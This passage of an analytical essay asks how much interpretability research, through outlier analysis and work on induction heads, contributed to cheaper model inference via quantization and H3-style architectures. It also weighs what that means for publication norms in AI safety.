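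Quantization does come up in the comments on the post. James Payor argued that capabilities researchers use up whatever understanding interpretability provides by building more complicated networks, perhaps because it "let them quantize the network better so they can run things faster". He mentioned no particular finding and conceded that his examples weren't great. Another commenter argued that publishing helps interpretability more than capabilities because far fewer people work on interpretability. A third replied that knowledge of neural networks can't be divided into safe and dangerous parts, just as quantum mechanics can't be divided into a branch for reactors and a branch for bombs.

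Interpretability researchers express less of this worry in more recent surveys. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, present faster inference (running a finished model) as a possible benefit of the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list four kinds of risk: false confidence in a model's safety, tools that fail in use, attackers who exploit published findings, and money diverted from other research. Their list does not include faster capabilities progress. They advise against publishing some detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, but say that the potential for misuse is not a reason to restrict interpretability research in general.

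Some evidence also still supports the suspicion that interpretability is too weak to matter. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and asked them to predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model's behaviour. They did no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The best-known example of a spillover concerns a different way of making models more efficient. Wache's *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* examines a December 2022 paper on an architecture called H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos. Ordinary attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. H3 uses state space models, which carry information forward in a running summary and need computation that grows much more slowly.

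H3's designers drew on Anthropic's research on induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that came after it. This lets a model continue "ABABA" with "B". The H3 paper sketches how a two-layer attention model could recall associations like this, and credits the sketch to Anthropic's work. The paper on Hyena, a successor to H3, says the work would not have been possible without research on the mechanisms of transformers, among other things.

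Wache doubted that either architecture would become the state of the art, but the two led Wache to take the risks of publishing more seriously. A commenter on the post argued that no advance credited to interpretability had yet held up in larger models. That argument looks weaker now, since Qwen3.5 and other large models use layers from the same broad family as H3, which need less compute, in place of most of their attention layers. Finding out whether research on induction heads influenced the design of those layers would take a separate history.

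Like Wache, Potts (2025) says in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that induction heads led to better state space models, and he gives H3 as an example. Unlike Wache, he welcomes this, and he counts H3 as a success because he is answering the charge that interpretability has produced no improvements.

Quantization has affected how people run models much more clearly than H3 has, but interpretability's contribution to quantization is harder to establish. The closest parallel to H3 is SpinQuant, which credited Anthropic's study of privileged bases, but QuaRot reached nearly the same method without that study. Nobody in this debate has described a similar independent route to H3, though it seems no one has looked for one.

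### Savings, outliers and interpretability researchers

Estimating how much interpretability research lowered the cost of running models requires knowing how much quantization saved, how much of that saving depended on the analysis of outliers, and how much of that analysis came from interpretability researchers.

Quantization's memory savings are easy to measure. Dettmers and colleagues reduced the memory that BLOOM-176B needs by a factor of 1.96. Current 4-bit formats, which use 4.25 or 4.5 bits per value, shrink the weights they cover by a factor of 3.6 to 3.8 compared with 16 bits. The financial savings are harder to estimate. A smaller model needs fewer processors, but the price of an answer also depends on how fast the model runs and how many users share the hardware. LLM.int8() saved hardware but often ran more slowly than the 16-bit model, while SmoothQuant saved both hardware and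 time. Better chips and better small models also lower prices, which makes quantization's contribution difficult to isolate.

Much of the memory saving didn't depend on handling outliers, because most of a model's memory goes to its weights and the outliers are in the activations. The developers of GLM-130B stored the weights in 8 bits but multiplied in 16 bits, although Dettmers and colleagues say they used insights from LLM.int8(). Outlier analysis matters more for speed, because fast integer multiplication requires the activations to be in 8 bits too.

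Even there, its share depends on the baseline. The table gives perplexities for the 13-billion-parameter model from the LLM.int8() experiments, including those of two methods that use a zero-point to fit the quantization grid to asymmetrically distributed values.

| Method | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 12.45 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 16.49 |
| 8-bit with a zero-point, one scale for everything | 13.94 |
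| 8-bit with a zero-point, separate scales for tokens and weight columns | 13.47 |
| 8-bit, one scale per token, with decomposition | 12.46 |

Adding decomposition to a scheme with one scale per token recovers nearly all of the 4.04 points lost to rounding. But a zero-point and finer scales recover 3.02 points without decomposition. If they are applied first, decomposition can add only about one point, or a quarter of the total. At 6.7 billion parameters, the zero-point and finer scales came within 0.08 points of full precision, which left almost nothing for decomposition to recover.

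The low estimate is probably too low in practice, because graphics processors lacked the instruction that makes zero-point arithmetic fast, and a model that is a full point worse may not be acceptable. The high estimate leaves out alternatives such as ZeroQuant's small groups. The share is probably smaller today than in 2022, because the best-known 4-bit releases apply neither smoothing nor rotation to their 4-bit weights.

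Dettmers and colleagues cite seven earlier studies in their discussion of outlier features. Two, by Bondarenko's and Wei's teams, were quantization research. Four were interpretability research in the ordinary sense, examining what language models represent and how they use it, and the last concerned a problem in training text generators. Although more of the cited studies were interpretability research, the documented use of quantization research was much greater, since the designers of decomposition and smoothing worked mainly from measurements by quantization researchers, including their own.

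The three quantities multiply, so interpretability's share of the saving shrinks quickly. If half of the saving depended on outlier analysis and interpretability researchers had supplied a tenth of that analysis, they would be responsible for a twentieth of the saving. These fractions are only illustrative, and credit is hard to divide when a method needs several ideas at once. For anyone worried about the pace of AI, it probably matters more how much later these methods would have arrived without interpretability research. Without the 2023 study of privileged bases, learned rotations might have arrived some months later. Decomposition and smoothing would not have been delayed, because they came before the study.

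### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

These estimates assume that one can tell interpretability researchers from quantization researchers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) found four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The narrow technical meaning covers only research that finds the causal mechanisms by which a network turns its input into its output. The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals, including its activations. The narrow cultural meaning covers any work by the community that calls itself by that name, which grew up largely around AI safety. The broad cultural meaning covers all interpretability research.

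The table applies these definitions to four pieces of outlier research. Some of the entries are open to argument.

| Research | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues on BERT, 2021 | In part | Yes | No | Yes |
| The outlier analysis in LLM.int8(), 2022 | In part at most | Yes | No | Arguably |
| Elhage and colleagues on privileged bases, 2023 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
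| Qualcomm's account of idle attention heads, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Arguably |

Dettmers and colleagues ran a causal test by setting outliers to zero and measuring the damage, but they didn't identify the mechanism that the outliers belong to, so LLM.int8() as a whole falls outside the narrow technical definition. Elhage and colleagues also asked a causal question, but it was about what in training puts the outliers on the axes, not about how the model turns an input into an output. The clearest example of mechanistic research in the table came from a chip company that wanted to quantize models.

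Under the broad technical definition, nearly all outlier analysis is interpretability, so the field can be credited with a large part in making 8-bit inference work. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, takes this view. It classes the outlier work of Dettmers and colleagues as "magnitude analysis", which means ranking a model's parts by the size of their numbers, and includes quantization among the applications of mechanistic interpretability. Some of the methods it describes use the kurtosis of the weights to identify layers that are hard to quantize, then give those layers more bits. The survey also calls magnitude analysis a lightweight heuristic, because a large value is not necessarily important.

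Similarly, Potts writes that the study of outlier values and attention sinks has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", and he counts this research as interpretability even when it is ad hoc. He doesn't say whether quantization is among the improvements.

Under the narrow technical definition, much less can be credited to interpretability research. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the use of mechanistic tools on quantized models as still preliminary, and earlier analysis as mostly a search for fragile layers. Qualcomm's account of idle heads meets the definition, but it came after smoothing. Its more important legacy may be the attention gates in recent Qwen models. These are the kind of capability gain that Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind, though the Qwen team arrived at the gate through its own experiments.

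People have a reason to define interpretability broadly when they want credit for it and narrowly when they want to show that it is harmless, but they should use the same definition for both purposes. If LLM.int8() counts as a success for the field, it also has to count as a case of the field making AI cheaper.

The narrow cultural definition is the most relevant to the question of what to publish, because only people in that community are likely to follow its norms. A norm of secrecy among safety researchers might have stopped Elhage and colleagues from publishing, but it would not have stopped Dettmers and colleagues, who wanted as many people as possible to use their software. Hobbhahn and Chan regard foundational insights as riskier to publish than the discovery of one more circuit, and Elhage and colleagues' study of why a model's axes are special is closer to a foundational insight.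 Withholding it would have done little to slow quantization, since QuaRot didn't depend on it, and would have deprived other researchers of the evidence about Adam, which several later studies of outliers set out to test. Publishing was the better choice in this case, although a single case can't rule out the rare, very consequential finding that worried Hobbhahn and Chan.

### What cheaper inference gave researchers

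Dettmers and colleagues presented cheaper inference, described so far as a drawback, as the purpose of their work. They wanted to make large models accessible, "in particular for researchers with the least resources", and expected academic institutions to do research they could not do before. The table shows the largest models they found to fit on typical equipment.

| Equipment | At 16 bits | With LLM.int8() |
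|---|---|---|
| Server with eight 40-gigabyte A100 processors | OPT-66B | OPT-175B or BLOOM-176B |
| Desktop with four 24-gigabyte consumer cards | OPT-30B | OPT-66B |
| Paid Google Colab account, 15 gigabytes | GPT-J, 6 billion | OPT-13B |
| Free Google Colab account, 12 gigabytes | GPT-2, 1.3 billion | T0 or T5, 11 billion |

This matters for interpretability in particular because researchers usually can't see or change a commercial model's activations through its public interface. They need a copy of the model on hardware they control. LLM.int8() suits them fairly well, because they can tolerate slow arithmetic more easily than a company serving customers can. The largest jump in the table is for people with no equipment of their own, who could run a model of 11 billion parameters instead of 1.3 billion. The table shows only what they could run, and it is much harder to say how much useful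 safety research resulted.

Companies also benefited from the method. Dettmers and colleagues acknowledged that organizations with many processors could now serve more models on the same hardware, and that this might widen the gap between rich and poor institutions. Halving the memory lets a university run a model that it previously could not, while a large company can use the same saving to serve more customers or run a larger model. The method gives safety researchers no advantage over anyone else, so whether it helped them on balance depends on whether a lack of access to large models had limited their work more than it limited the companies' work.
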